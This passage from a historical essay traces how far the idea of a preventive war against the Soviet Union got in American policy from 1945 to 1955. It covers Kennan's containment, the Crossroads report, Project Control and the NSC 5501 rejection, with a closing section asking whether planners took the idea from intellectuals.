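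President Harry Truman stated the moral objection more simply on 1 September 1950, a week after Navy Secretary Matthews had publicly called for a war to compel peace. In a broadcast on Korea, Truman listed eight American beliefs and aims (Truman Library, 1950). The seventh was that Americans did not believe in "aggressive or preventive war", which he called "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries". He based this objection on the kind of country the United States was and did not estimate whether an attack would succeed. He also had foreign audiences to reassure, because the broadcast described plans to increase the armed forces from about 1.5 million people to nearly 3 million and urged China to stay out of the Korean War.

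Ridgway shared the moral objection. In May 1954, after a study group under the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the option of deliberately bringing on a war, he protested that this was contrary to the country's founding principles. He also had an institutional interest, since Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear air power was taking money and men from the army. But he held the same view long after he retired, when that interest had gone. American Heritage's *Gen. Ridgway*, a summary of the conclusions he had reached after some twenty years as a civilian, includes the view that the United States should "categorically reject" preventive war with nuclear weapons as a step "down the road of international immorality".

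### Holding the Soviet Union without a war

George Kennan, the diplomat who gave containment its name, did not think Soviet leaders were friendly. His long telegram from Moscow, reprinted in Kennan (1946), *Excerpts from Telegraphic Message from Moscow of February 22, 1946*, begins with the official Soviet doctrine that permanent peaceful coexistence with the capitalist world was impossible, and quotes Stalin's 1927 prediction that a socialist and a capitalist centre would battle for command of the world economy. Someone who read that as a plan for war could easily set *p* close to 1.

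Kennan read it differently. He taught at the new National War College in Washington in the academic year 1946–47, and his lecture of 16 September 1946 there is the first in Kennan (1991), *Measures Short of War*. He also spoke at other military schools, including Anderson's Air War College. In July 1947 he published his argument in *Foreign Affairs* under the pseudonym "X". Its central recommendation, quoted in Wright's *Mr. "X" and Containment*, was "a long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment".

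In the X article, Kennan argued that Soviet leaders believed history would give them victory, so they had no deadline and could retreat when they met firm resistance. Steady counter-pressure could therefore hold them without a war. Kennan also thought that Soviet power was more brittle than it looked. The population was exhausted, the economy was uneven, and nobody knew how the party would manage the transfer of power after Stalin. If disunity ever paralysed the party, he wrote, Soviet Russia might fall overnight from great strength to being among "the weakest and most pitiable" of societies (quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Kennan's "X" Plus Fifty*, 1997). The West had to outlast its rival while keeping its own institutions healthy.

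Kennan suggested that the Soviet system might break up or mellow after ten or fifteen years of containment. It took more than forty, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without having fought the United States. This shows that containment could outlast Soviet power, but not how likely that was in 1947, since the two countries came close to war at least once, over Cuba in 1962.

Patience also gave the Soviet Union time to build atomic bombs. Bernard Brodie, who taught alongside Kennan at the National War College, explained why the West might accept this. Zellen credits Brodie with helping to connect civilian theorists and military strategists. In *The Absolute Weapon*, a book he edited in 1946, Brodie wrote that the military's chief purpose had so far been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". An attacker who expected atomic retaliation would gain nothing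 from attacking, so the first task was to make sure that enough American weapons would survive a surprise attack to retaliate.

Brodie also argued that a lead in numbers matters less as arsenals grow, a point Time repeated in 1950. He concluded, more hopefully, that a country that needs only enough bombs to retaliate does not have to keep its lead.

Brodie later admitted that the argument for preventive war had some logic before 1950. This is consistent with his theory, because mutual deterrence requires two countries that can each retaliate, and the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs to retaliate with during the American monopoly. In those years an opponent of preventive war had to argue that the Red Army threatened Europe, that American bombers might not reach their targets, or that such a war was immoral.

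Nitze's group wanted a more military form of containment than Kennan did. They feared that on current trends the Soviet Union's atomic strength might create a disastrous situation by 1954, and they proposed building up Western forces fast enough to ensure that this date was "pushed into the future". In effect, they accepted that the West's advantage was shrinking and tried to make it last longer. They thought the West could afford this. The United States was devoting about 22 percent of its national product to its military, foreign aid and investment combined, and in an emergency it could raise that share to more than half.

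In December 1954 the National Security Council's planners wrote in NSC 5440, a draft policy statement, that they saw no prospect of stopping the growth of Soviet nuclear forces except by agreement or large-scale military action. They also wrote that starting such action was not acceptable to the United States or its major allies. A bracketed passage added that if Soviet leaders came to believe the United States was bent on aggressive war, they might feel forced to start one themselves. Talk of preventive war could therefore raise *p*, the probability that advocates cited to justify it.

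### International control and its failure

Supporters of international control of atomic energy accepted more of Russell's premises than Kennan did. They expected an arms race that might well end in war and thought the American monopoly would be short. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised the government in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But supporters of international control hoped to remove the danger by agreement before any rival had an arsenal.

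*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plan for international control that a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed in March 1946. A United Nations authority would control all the raw materials for bombs and carry out every activity with military uses. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed, no single state would have all the facilities. The plan addressed the fear behind preventive war, because nobody would need to strike first at a rival with no bomb factory of its own.

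Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan that June, made the terms harsher. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which might include atomic attack. He also wanted Soviet resources surveyed first, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Under Andrei Gromyko's Soviet counter-proposal, the United States would go first, destroying its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each state would punish violations under its own laws. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. In the final vote in December, ten countries supported the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the failure, including deep mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946, they write, the American administration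 was negotiating only for propaganda.

Supporters of this plan could easily come to support an ultimatum, because Baruch's version already relied on force. The only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was the threat of war. Russell would have made the same threat earlier, to a country that refused to join. He still believed that rival arsenals would lead to atomic war, and the Soviet Union had rejected the peaceful way to prevent such arsenals. Other supporters of control, such as Acheson, drew a different conclusion. As secretary of state in 1950, he backed NSC-68 and its military build-up.

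Distrust of agreements led some officers towards threats as well. In June 1954 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) told the secretary of defense that Soviet bad faith would make any disarmament agreement "sterile". They recommended that the United States stop negotiating until Soviet behaviour changed, and that the West press its "just demands" while the United States still had atomic superiority, which they expected to last only until the late 1950s. They wanted the Soviet government to see that refusing to settle would put its survival at grave risk, but they did not propose an attack.

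### If a strike became cheap and reliable

If a state could disable a rival's weapons with almost no loss of life and almost no chance of failure, the claim that preventive war does not work would no longer hold. Eisenhower's main argument would also fail, because the strike would be the "quick police action" that he thought nuclear weapons had made impossible.

An attack that avoided mass destruction would reduce fears about the aftermath, since Ridgway and Carney were worried about the chaos such destruction would cause. Some fears would remain, because a country that kept its cities and scientists could rebuild its weapons. The victor would have to strike again and again or control a people it had attacked without provocation.

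Containment would still be defensible, but only with much stronger evidence. If the strike did one-hundredth of the harm of the later war and had a 99 percent chance of working, it would be expected to do less harm than waiting once the chance of that war exceeded 2 percent. Kennan had good reasons to think that war was avoidable, but he could hardly have shown that its probability was below 2 percent. Brodie's argument for deterrence would be weakened more, because a rival whose weapons cannot survive the first strike cannot retaliate.

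Some of the moral objections would weaken too. Nitze's group based its objection partly on public revulsion, which a nearly bloodless strike might not provoke, and Ridgway's later statement was specifically about nuclear weapons. Truman's objection would still apply, because he condemned starting such a war regardless of how much harm it did.

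## How far the idea got in American military planning, 1945–1955

In April 1950, Nitze's group advised against preventive war in a paper that listed war among the president's options. The idea had therefore reached the fourth stage on the five-stage scale of adoption, in which an option is put to leaders. Officers who favoured striking first had argued for it inside the armed services since at least 1947, and one version of their case had already gone to Truman.

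American planners wrote a great deal about striking the Soviet Union early and hard, but most of this writing concerned a war that had already begun or seemed imminent.

### War plans and plans to start a war

From 1946, planners for the Joint Chiefs of Staff drafted a series of plans for war with the Soviet Union. In Pincher, which went through four drafts between April and June 1946, bombers would fly from Britain, Egypt and India while the navy guarded the sea routes and blockaded the Soviet fleet. Meanwhile, the United States would mobilise for an invasion, which the planners hoped the bombing would make unnecessary. The Joint Chiefs never approved Pincher. In November 1947 they approved Broiler, which kept the early atomic offensive but assumed smaller forces.

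Crankshaft followed in 1948. Its targets included aircraft factories, refineries, submarine docks and command centres. Its drafters considered attacking the population instead of industry to break the Soviet will, but decided that they did not know enough about how killing people affected a country's will to fight.

These plans covered how to fight a war but did not recommend starting one. Gentile reports that in early postwar studies, planners expected the Soviet Union to avoid a major conflict for several years, and thought that if war came, it would be because Soviet leaders had misjudged the risks. George Lincoln, who headed the Joint Strategic Plans Group, wrote in April 1947 that another war would be "the equivalent of an Armageddon".

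Planners drew up Dropshot in 1949 for a war in 1957 that they assumed Soviet aggression would start. The plan would have put hundreds of atomic bombs on Soviet targets. Some popular accounts present such plans, most often Dropshot, as proof that the United States was preparing to attack. The title of Gentile's article, *Planning for Preventive War*, could mislead readers in the same way. Gentile shows that preventive war suited the way these officers thought about bombing, but he quotes nothing from Pincher, Broiler or Crankshaft in which planners ask the president to begin a war.

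Pre-emption is harder to separate from preventive war. In February 1947 the Joint Chiefs sent out guidance on preparing industry for war. They feared a surprise attack that would cripple American factories before the country could arm. If there was too little warning, they wrote, the United States would have to recognise early that war was "practically at hand" and that "early U.S. entry will yield important military advantages". The word "entry" suggests a war others had started or were about to start. The Joint Chiefs were therefore arguing for moving quickly in a crisis, and at most for pre-emption. But they did not explain how anyone would know that war was practically at hand, and an officer who thought war inevitable could believe at any time that it was.

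### Redefining an act of war

Anderson dealt with this difficulty by redefining an attack. His 1947 report on the air campaigns against Japan, part of the US Strategic Bombing Survey, counted a hostile build-up as an act of war. He concluded that destroying the hostile force before the enemy can use it "is defensive action and not aggression".

The passage appeared in an official report, but it was Anderson's own reflection at the end of a history of bombing. Nobody had asked the survey to study preventive war, and the passage did not name the Soviet Union or say when an attack should come. It therefore belongs to the first stage, a published argument.

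A similar passage got much further. In the summer of 1946 the United States exploded two atomic bombs among target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in tests called Operation Crossroads. Karl Compton, a physicist and the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the board that the Joint Chiefs set up to evaluate the results. Its members and advisers were mostly senior officers, including Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer, the army's director of plans, and Admiral Ralph Ofstie.

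The board's report, finished in December 1947, covered far more than damage to ships. The board wrote that atomic bombs, used together with biological and chemical weapons, could "depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface". Because an enemy with such weapons could attack by surprise, it wanted the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression". It argued that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence, and that American forces had to be ready to use them "before a potential enemy can inflict significant damage upon us".

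The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider the change. Before sending the report to the White House, they put brackets around the paragraphs on striking first so that Truman could find and weigh them. They wrote in their covering letter that this was a political decision for the commander in chief. As Gentile points out, they did not try to discredit the proposal, although they did not press Truman to accept it either.

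Forrestal added a letter explaining that the bracketed paragraphs would require Congress to pass a law with new definitions of aggression and of incipient attack, meaning an attack in its early stages. The law would make it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic retaliation to prevent or hinder an atomic attack on the United States.

Gentile reads this as a euphemism for preventive war. He thinks Forrestal's "retaliation" makes sense only if America was already at war, so that retaliation and prevention became the same thing. It seems at least as likely that Forrestal's meaning depended on how early an attack could count as having begun. An incipient attack could mean bombers on the runway, in which case he was describing pre-emption, or a bomb factory under construction, as in Anderson's report, in which case the law would have committed the president to preventive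 war. Forrestal left that definition to whoever drafted the law.

The Crossroads report took the idea of striking before an enemy attack to the fourth stage, more than two years before NSC-68. The proposal Truman received was for standing authority to strike first in some future emergency, not for an attack on the Soviet Union while it had no bomb. Congress never passed a law granting that authority.

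### What officers told one another

Ofstie was blunter in a classified memorandum he sent to the Navy's General Board in April 1948. In Gentile's account, it strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons, and this proposal did not depend on Soviet preparations. Ofstie also hinted that he would be willing to make a surprise attack with bacteria if there was evidence that the Soviet Union intended to use biological weapons. The memorandum shows that support for preventive war extended beyond the air force, but it was one admiral's opinion, so it belongs at the second stage, professional discussion.

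In his lectures at the Air War College, Anderson told students that most of the bombers in an attack on the United States would reach their targets, since no defence could stop them all. He concluded that the only real defence was to destroy an enemy's air power at its source, including the factories. The lectures gave his 1947 definition a military rationale, because attacking first can look like self-defence if waiting means being hit.

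Some contributors to the Air University's quarterly made similar arguments. In the autumn of 1947 Dale Smith proposed sending bombers on one-way missions over the Soviet Union, since few of them had the range to return. He wrote that "the best defense is the first offense in force". A year later Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wanted the air force to "enlighten" the public about atomic war, so that the country's leaders would have the power to act against an enemy that was preparing to attack.

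Gentile counts Deichelmann's editorial as a case for preventive war, but attacking an enemy that is already preparing its own attack could be pre-emption. Gentile also groups Wedemeyer with Anderson and Matthews. His evidence is a January 1947 lecture at the National War College, in which Wedemeyer warned that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and could inflict a catastrophic defeat by surprise. As Gentile summarises it, the lecture did not propose an American first strike.

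Many officers expected the Soviet Union to strike first if it chose war, which Gentile calls "reverse-preventive war". That expectation could support either keeping a large bomber force ready to answer an attack or using the force before the attack came.

Most of the air force's leaders seem to have defended the first in public. In *Embracing the Bomb*, a thesis based largely on the papers of air force generals, Cillessen (1997) asks how these men came to accept planning for the deaths of millions. He finds that they believed America would never fight an unjust war. If war came, they thought, the United States would not be the aggressor, the aggressor would be responsible for the use of the bomb, and elected civilians would give the order. Some had supported early proposals for international control of atomic weapons.

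An officer who reasons this way can plan an atomic offensive with a clear conscience, but he will have trouble recommending a preventive war unless he first redefines aggression, as Anderson did. In the winter of 1954–55 Smith, by then a brigadier general, published "The Morality of Retaliation", in which he called the Soviet Union a "brute" and a "maniac". Even so, the word "retaliation" in the title implies that the United States would attack only after the Soviet Union had.

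### August and September 1950

The argument became public on 25 August 1950, two months into the Korean War, when Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, spoke at the 150th anniversary of the Boston Navy Yard. He said that American patriots had become "aggressors for freedom" by starting a war with the mother country, and that Americans should now be willing to become "aggressors for peace". He acknowledged that democracies did not usually pursue harmony by force, but said the United States should declare that it was willing to do anything for peace, including starting a war to compel other countries to cooperate.

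Matthews did not say whom the United States should attack or when. He was arguing partly for a declaration, which might have frightened Moscow without a war. But nobody took this as a diplomatic signal. The next morning *The New York Times* reported that he favoured war for peace, and a day later it ran a headline saying that the United States had disowned his talk.

The public argument continued after the disavowal. A New Yorker named Edwin Hopkins sent Matthews the words of a marching song he had written, "What Are We Waiting For". The *Chicago Daily Tribune* reported a speech by the head of the American Legion, a large veterans' organisation, under the headline "Line Up World for War". On 1 September Hanson Baldwin, the military correspondent of *The New York Times*, wrote an article about the "war of prevention".

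Anderson's remarks appeared in the middle of this. Time quoted him as saying that, if ordered to, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". Matthews had spoken generally about aggression for the sake of peace, but Anderson was offering to carry out a particular attack. By 2 September newspapers were reporting his removal, alongside Truman's broadcast of the previous evening condemning preventive war. Gentile says Anderson was removed both because his remarks challenged containment and because they had terrified the American people. Matthews, a civilian and a member of the administration, kept his job until the following summer.

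*Time* also pointed out a flaw in Anderson's plan. Anderson evidently meant the factories that made Soviet bombs when he said "nests", but an attack on factories would miss the bombs already made and hidden. *Time* guessed that the Soviet Union had more than ten bombs and fewer than sixty, enough for "dreadful retaliation". Nobody outside the Soviet Union knew the number, which was a reason to doubt that a week would be enough.

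It is harder to tell how many Americans agreed with Anderson. According to *Time*, people kept talking about preventive war even after Truman had "muffled" official discussion of it, but the magazine gave no figures. Letters such as Hopkins's came from people who cared enough to write. The Gallup polls that Cillessen collects asked about the bomb itself. In September 1945, 69 percent of Americans thought it was good that the atomic bomb had been developed and 17 percent thought it was bad. By October 1947 the figures were 55 and 38 percent, although 70 percent wanted the country to keep making bombs. Someone could hold any of these views and still oppose starting a war, so the polls are weak evidence of support for Matthews or Anderson.

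The episode gave the idea its largest audience without moving it any closer to adoption. Brodie wrote to Anderson on 2 September that the affair had put his view before the nation "in a much more forceful and commanding way" than would otherwise have been possible. But Matthews had spoken to a crowd and Anderson to a reporter, and there is no sign that either proposed it to Truman.

### Project Control

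The next serious attempt also came from the Air War College, but this time in secret. Colonel Raymond Sleeper, who was on its faculty, had attended a 1948 briefing where the air force told State Department officials how it would bomb Soviet cities. Kennan told the officers that the bombing would only convince the Russians that Americans were barbarians. Sleeper concluded that the air force had built its strategy around an attack that political leaders did not want to make. *Project Control* (Dean 1984) gives the full account.

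Sleeper wanted to use American air superiority to change Soviet behaviour, if possible without a general war. His model was Britain's use of aircraft to control tribes in the Middle East between the world wars. His study, Project Control, first examined whether the Western powers could have controlled Germany and Japan this way before 1939, and then applied the answer to the Soviet Union.

The plan had three phases. In the persuasion phase, the United States would fly air patrols close to Soviet borders, send reconnaissance planes deep into Soviet territory, and press for the unification of Germany and the dismantling of the Iron Curtain. If the Soviet government did not give way, the United States would move to the pressure phase, which consisted mainly of an atomic offensive. The attacks would be aimed chiefly at military targets, above all the Soviet long-range bomber force, and would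 escalate in steps so that Moscow could negotiate at any point. The last phase, administration, covered running the country afterwards. Sleeper's team studied the Soviet army, party, police and national minorities partly to find groups that could replace the Communists in power.

The team also proposed a new definition of aggression. Clear signs that the Soviet Union was preparing an attack would count as an aggressive act and would require a pre-emptive strike. This was narrower than Anderson's definition, under which building a hostile force was enough. Dean lists Anderson among the project's advisers.

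Project Control was more accurately an ultimatum in stages than a plan for preventive war, as it is sometimes described. The Soviet Union could avoid attack by yielding, but the demands included giving up much of its position in Europe. If the Soviet government refused, the United States would start a war in the second phase. The team based the timetable on the assumptions that American superiority would last until at least 1957 and that coercion would no longer work once the Soviet Union had caught up.

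The team's own research weakened the case for acting quickly. After much argument, its members concluded that Moscow's first priority was to preserve the Communist regime and the security of Russia, rather than to conquer the world. A government with that priority has good reason to avoid a war it might lose and to resist a plan designed to replace it.

The air force called the project "unusually significant" but gave it few resources. Sleeper asked for nearly 100 staff and about $220,000, and in July 1953 headquarters told him to manage with what the Air University had. He began in August with two officers, four civilians and a stenographer. A research institute on the same base found $100,000 for academic consultants, and more than 100 student officers eventually took part. By March 1954 they had written several thousand pages. The project was a real staff study, the third stage, though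 it owed much of its existence to Sleeper's persistence.

Sleeper then condensed the study into a briefing, which he gave in Florida on 24 May 1954 to the air force's senior commanders, including Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command. Lieutenant General Laurence Kuter, who ran the Air University, reported that the secretary of the air force wanted the briefing to go to the White House immediately. Over the summer Sleeper briefed Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense; Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA; Robert Cutler, who managed the National Security Council's business for the president; and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

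Radford was enthusiastic about the plan. He believed the United States had the military strength to carry it out and wanted it sent up to the White House. But he also thought that controlling the Soviet Union would be practical only if the allies agreed unanimously. Those allies were within easy reach of the Red Army, so requiring their unanimous agreement nearly amounted to rejecting the plan.

In July the air force asked the CIA to help test the plan in a war game. The U.S. Air Force's *War Gaming Project Control* (1954), a file of letters between the two, shows that the Air University was to spend four months on the persuasion phase and leave the rest for later. The CIA agreed to lend an officer, but Richard Bissell, an assistant to Dulles, recommended that the agency's participants make clear that taking part did not mean supporting the plan's conclusions. An agency's presence at a war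 game is therefore poor evidence that it had adopted the idea.

Sleeper returned to a bomber wing later that year, and the project faded without him. Dean does not mention a briefing for Eisenhower, so Project Control seems to have stopped just short of the fourth stage. It had reached the president's advisers but perhaps not the president, who alone could have ordered it. Parts of it may have lasted longer. Sleeper later said that his briefing to Bernard Schriever, then an air force colonel, might have been the first step towards the U-2 spy plane, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. That claim rests on Sleeper's recollection almost thirty years later, and the United States had many other reasons to want photographs of Soviet airfields.

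### Eisenhower's memorandum and the Advance Study Group

While Sleeper was looking for staff, President Eisenhower was thinking about preventive war independently of the Air University. In early September 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles suggested a spectacular effort to relax tensions with the Soviet Union. Eisenhower replied in a memorandum on 8 September that the government should explain the danger to the public more patiently.

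He wrote that if Soviet leaders understood the new weapons and still refused international control, Americans had to assume they were considering using them aggressively. The United States would then have to be ready at every moment to inflict more damage than it suffered. If that contest went on indefinitely, its cost would drive the country either to war or into some form of dictatorship. In those circumstances, the government would have to consider whether "our duty to future generations did not require us to initiate war" at the best moment it could choose.

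This is the clearest evidence that an American president took the idea seriously. Eisenhower started from a worry about what an endless arms race would do to the United States itself, rather than from a Soviet attack or even a shrinking American lead. Waiting therefore looked harmful even if the Soviet Union never attacked. He was adding to the earlier inequality a harm from peace itself that Russell and Anderson had mostly left out.

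But the passage is conditional at every step, and Eisenhower was writing privately to one colleague. He did not ask anyone to prepare a plan. Within days he suggested that both countries hand over some of their nuclear material for peaceful use, a proposal he announced in December as "Atoms for Peace". That summer he had listened to a team argue for rolling back Soviet power even at "a substantial risk of general war", and had written in his notes that global war as a defence of freedom was almost a contradiction in terms. His memorandum doesn't fit well on the scale of adoption, because he thought of the option himself, without a staff proposing it to him.

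The Joint Chiefs' small Advance Study Group, which worked on long-range problems, did so the next year. In the spring of 1954 it raised the possibility of "deliberately precipitating war with the USSR in the near future", before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat to the United States. The group's paper neither redefined aggression nor set out a series of demands, and no other American staff paper of the period seems to have put preventive war so plainly.

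Historians usually write that Eisenhower heard this proposal in a briefing around mid-1954, which would put it at the fourth stage. The best-known record of the paper is Ridgway's protest of 17 May. The Strategy Bridge's *The Army Looks to the Future* quotes his view that starting a preventive war would demonstrate "our complete and utter moral bankruptcy". Because he opposed the idea so strongly, his protest is not ideal evidence of whether the group recommended such a war or listed it among several possibilities.

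The 1954 group may have been the successor to an earlier, three-man Advanced Study Group. The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Suggested Security Study Writer Says* reports that in 1946 James Conant, the president of Harvard, advised Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, to free a few of his brightest young officers to "read anything that struck their fancy". This led to the earlier group, whose work passed to the Joint Chiefs in 1949. Its long report emphasised the need for a positive philosophy of freedom and democracy, a very different subject from the 1954 group's.

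The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not go as far as their study group. In their memorandum of 23 June 1954, they recommended pressing the West's demands while the United States was still ahead. They listed acts that would show Soviet good faith, including freeing Eastern Europe and withdrawing Soviet forces to Soviet borders, and warned that the United States might sometimes have to act without all its allies. They asked for their views to go to the National Security Council. That request brought a policy of pressure to the fourth stage, but the threat was of "counteraction" to Soviet aggression.

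Some of this may have leaked. When a reporter asked Eisenhower that August about talk of preventive war in high places, he gave the dismissive answer described earlier. The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, headlined its report *U.S. Rejects Proposal For Preventive War* (1954), treating the talk as an actual proposal. But the reporter did not mention a study group or Project Control, and could equally have been thinking of speeches.

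### How the government ruled it out

The decision came in a review of basic national security policy at the end of 1954. In a draft, NSC 5440, the National Security Council Planning Board wrote that America and its allies had to reject both preventive war and "acts intended to provoke war". The Advance Study Group's idea was to precipitate a war, which might have meant provoking the Soviet Union into firing first. A ban on preventive war alone would not have ruled that out.

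The council discussed the draft on 21 December. According to the record of the meeting, National Security Council (1954), John Foster Dulles said that "of course we have ruled out preventive war". He then addressed a policy some people still wanted, using American atomic superiority to break up the Soviet bloc. He had some sympathy with the Joint Chiefs' wish for a more dynamic policy, having campaigned for one in 1952, but he thought that trying to overthrow the governments of China and Eastern Europe would lead to general war. Even if it succeeded without one, the Soviet Union would keep its nuclear weapons, which were "the heart of the problem". He thought an ultimatum against further Soviet expansion had the same defect, and that either policy would wreck the alliance.

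Dulles came close to conceding the advocates' main point. He accepted, as the Planning Board had also written, that if measures short of war could not stop the growth of the Soviet arsenal, only a war or an agreement could. He still preferred to let the arsenal grow, because he thought that time might loosen Moscow's hold on its allies and that a leadership that had to consult them would be less able to launch a sudden attack.

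George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, called preventive war "obviously out" and wanted the country to learn to live with a balance of power. Eisenhower objected that if the United States abandoned India, as Humphrey seemed willing to do, it would also lose the Middle East and end up in a situation requiring preventive war. He meant this as a warning, but it shows that the idea was still thinkable in private, despite what he had told reporters in August. General Nathan Twining, the air force chief of staff, sat in for Radford and added nothing to the Joint Chiefs' written comments.

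In January 1955 Eisenhower approved the final version, NSC 5501, which still rejected preventive war. A later National Security Council statement of basic policy, written when officials already spoke of relative nuclear parity, repeated that preventive war was "not an acceptable course" and applied this to China as well as the Soviet Union. Preventive war therefore never reached the fifth stage, adopted policy, though its rejection did. NSC 5501 did not settle what American forces should do if they saw Soviet bombers preparing to take off, and the government continued to treat that as a separate question.

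The historian Marc Trachtenberg, who has studied officials' worry that the American nuclear lead was a "wasting asset", considers preventive-war thinking surprisingly widespread in these years. He seems right about what officers and officials discussed, but far fewer of them wrote proposals, and most of the documents that reached the most senior officials recommended measures short of preventive war.

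| Document or event | Date | Author | Proposal | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pincher, Broiler and Crankshaft | 1946–48 | Joint Chiefs' planners | An early atomic offensive in a war with the Soviet Union | None: plans for fighting a war, not starting one |
| Bombing survey report on the Pacific air war | 1947 | Orvil Anderson, main author | Treat a hostile military build-up as an act of war | Published argument |
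| Articles in the Air University's quarterly | 1947–48 | Dale Smith, Matthew Deichelmann | Strike first, and prepare the public to support it | Professional discussion |
| Crossroads report | December 1947 | Board under Karl Compton | Redefine aggression so that the United States can strike before an attack | Option put to leaders |
| Memorandum to the Navy's General Board | April 1948 | Ralph Ofstie | A largely nuclear preventive war | Professional discussion |
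| NSC-68 | April 1950 | Paul Nitze's group | Considers preventive war and rejects it | Option put to leaders |
| Boston speech | 25 August 1950 | Francis Matthews | Be willing to start a war to compel peace | Published argument |
| Newspaper interview | About 1 September 1950 | Orvil Anderson | Bomb Soviet atomic plants | Published argument |
| Memorandum to Dulles | 8 September 1953 | Dwight Eisenhower | Asks whether an endless arms race could make starting a war a duty | None: a leader's private reflection |
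| Project Control | 1953–54 | Raymond Sleeper's team | Coerce the Soviet Union by stages, up to atomic attack | Staff study, briefed to the president's advisers |
| Advance Study Group paper | Spring 1954 | Study group under the Joint Chiefs | Consider deliberately bringing on a war soon | Option put to leaders, if Eisenhower was briefed |
| Memorandum on negotiations | 23 June 1954 | Joint Chiefs of Staff | Press demands while still ahead, without proposing an attack | Option put to leaders, for pressure short of war |
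| NSC 5440, approved as NSC 5501 | December 1954 – January 1955 | National Security Council | Reject preventive war and acts meant to provoke war | Adopted policy, as a rejection |

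## Did planners take the idea from intellectuals?

Russell, Burnham and Anderson all concluded that the United States might have to use or threaten force before its lead disappeared. Public thinkers may have made this idea respectable, and people who moved between the universities and the armed services may have brought it to the military staffs. Alternatively, airmen may already have taken most of it from the bombing theory of the 1920s and 1930s and from Pearl Harbor, and would have written much the same papers without Russell's arguments.

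The evidence that airmen already had the idea is much stronger than the evidence that they took it from intellectuals. But bombing theory accounts for only part of their argument, and some of the people who may have passed the idea to planners had real access to the government.

### What airmen already believed

The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that no defence could stop a fleet of bombers, so a country had to destroy the enemy's air force before it took off. He wrote that it was easier to destroy the "nests and eggs" on the ground than to hunt the birds in the air. In the United States, Billy Mitchell argued for the supremacy of bombers. Air force officers still treat these men as the founders of their subject. Meilinger's *Paths of Heaven* begins with Douhet, then covers the British theorists Hugh Trenchard and John Slessor, followed by Mitchell.

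Anderson's lectures at the Air War College followed Douhet closely in their call to destroy enemy air power at its source. In 1950 he spoke of Soviet "A-bomb nests". The word "nests" alone is weak evidence of Douhet's influence, since soldiers also talk about machine-gun nests, but Anderson used it with Douhet's reasoning and had studied at a school that taught Douhet. If Gentile has the date right, Anderson made his remark about hitting first in 1943, two years before Russell wrote anything about the bomb.

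Much of this thinking survived Hiroshima. Gentile finds that planners saw the atomic bomb as a more powerful way to do what bombers already did. In October 1945 the Joint Chiefs approved a report that proposed using the bomb on industrial areas and cities to make an enemy yield "through terror and disintegration of national morale". Douhet had hoped for the same effect from gas and incendiaries. Alexander de Seversky's *Air Power Key to Survival* also treated the bomb as a new weapon for an existing strategy. De Seversky, an aviator and popular writer, had worked with Mitchell and later advised Project Control.

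Pearl Harbor gave officers a second reason to think about striking first. Gentile writes that some American leaders feared total war could come without warning, as it had in Hawaii, and thought the country might prevent this by detecting an enemy's intention to attack and attacking first. People who had lived through December 1941 could have reached this idea without intellectuals suggesting it.

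The link between interwar theory and Project Control is clearer still. Sleeper openly borrowed his model from the Royal Air Force, and Slessor was one of his advisers. The link meets the tests of contact, timing and citation, and does so better than any claim about Russell or Burnham.

Even so, bombing theory covered how to fight a war once a country had decided on one, not whether to start one because the country's lead was about to disappear. Many officers who learned the theory rejected starting a war for that reason. General Vandenberg, who relieved Anderson, had graduated from the same Tactical School in 1935. The theory therefore explains why hitting first seemed sensible to airmen, but not why a few of them wanted to start a war at a time of their choosing.

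To favor preventive war, an officer had to believe that the American nuclear lead was temporary and that the Soviet Union was bent on conflict. Wedemeyer's lecture of January 1947 shows that senior officers were already warning one another about a Soviet bomb. On Soviet intentions, officers certainly read one civilian, Kennan, because Forrestal had his long telegram circulated widely in the services in 1946. Kennan wanted patience, but an officer who took only his passages on Soviet hostility and combined them with Douhet's ideas could come to favor preventive war without reading Russell or Burnham.

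### What the officers cited

None of the passages that Gentile quotes from Anderson, Ofstie, Smith, Deichelmann or the Crossroads board mentions Russell, Burnham or the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and his notes cite none of the three. This is only weak evidence that planners did not take the idea from intellectuals, because Gentile's article is short and about war plans, and officers who had taken an argument from a controversial philosopher might have preferred not to say so.

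Outside ideas did reach the air force's professional journal. The summer 1950 issue of the Air University Quarterly Review contained a colonel's article on military decisions and the mathematical theory of games, a chaplain's on the morality of war, and another officer's on "Air Power and the Heartland". Game theory was von Neumann's subject, so his mathematics had reached air force readers by the year he supposedly asked why not bomb today. But game theory is not in itself an argument for war, because a player can use it to choose only after somebody has decided what each outcome is worth.

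The British geographer Halford Mackinder called the interior of Eurasia the "heartland", and Burnham used the word too. If Burnham and an air force officer both described the Soviet Union as the master of the heartland, each could have got the idea from Mackinder.

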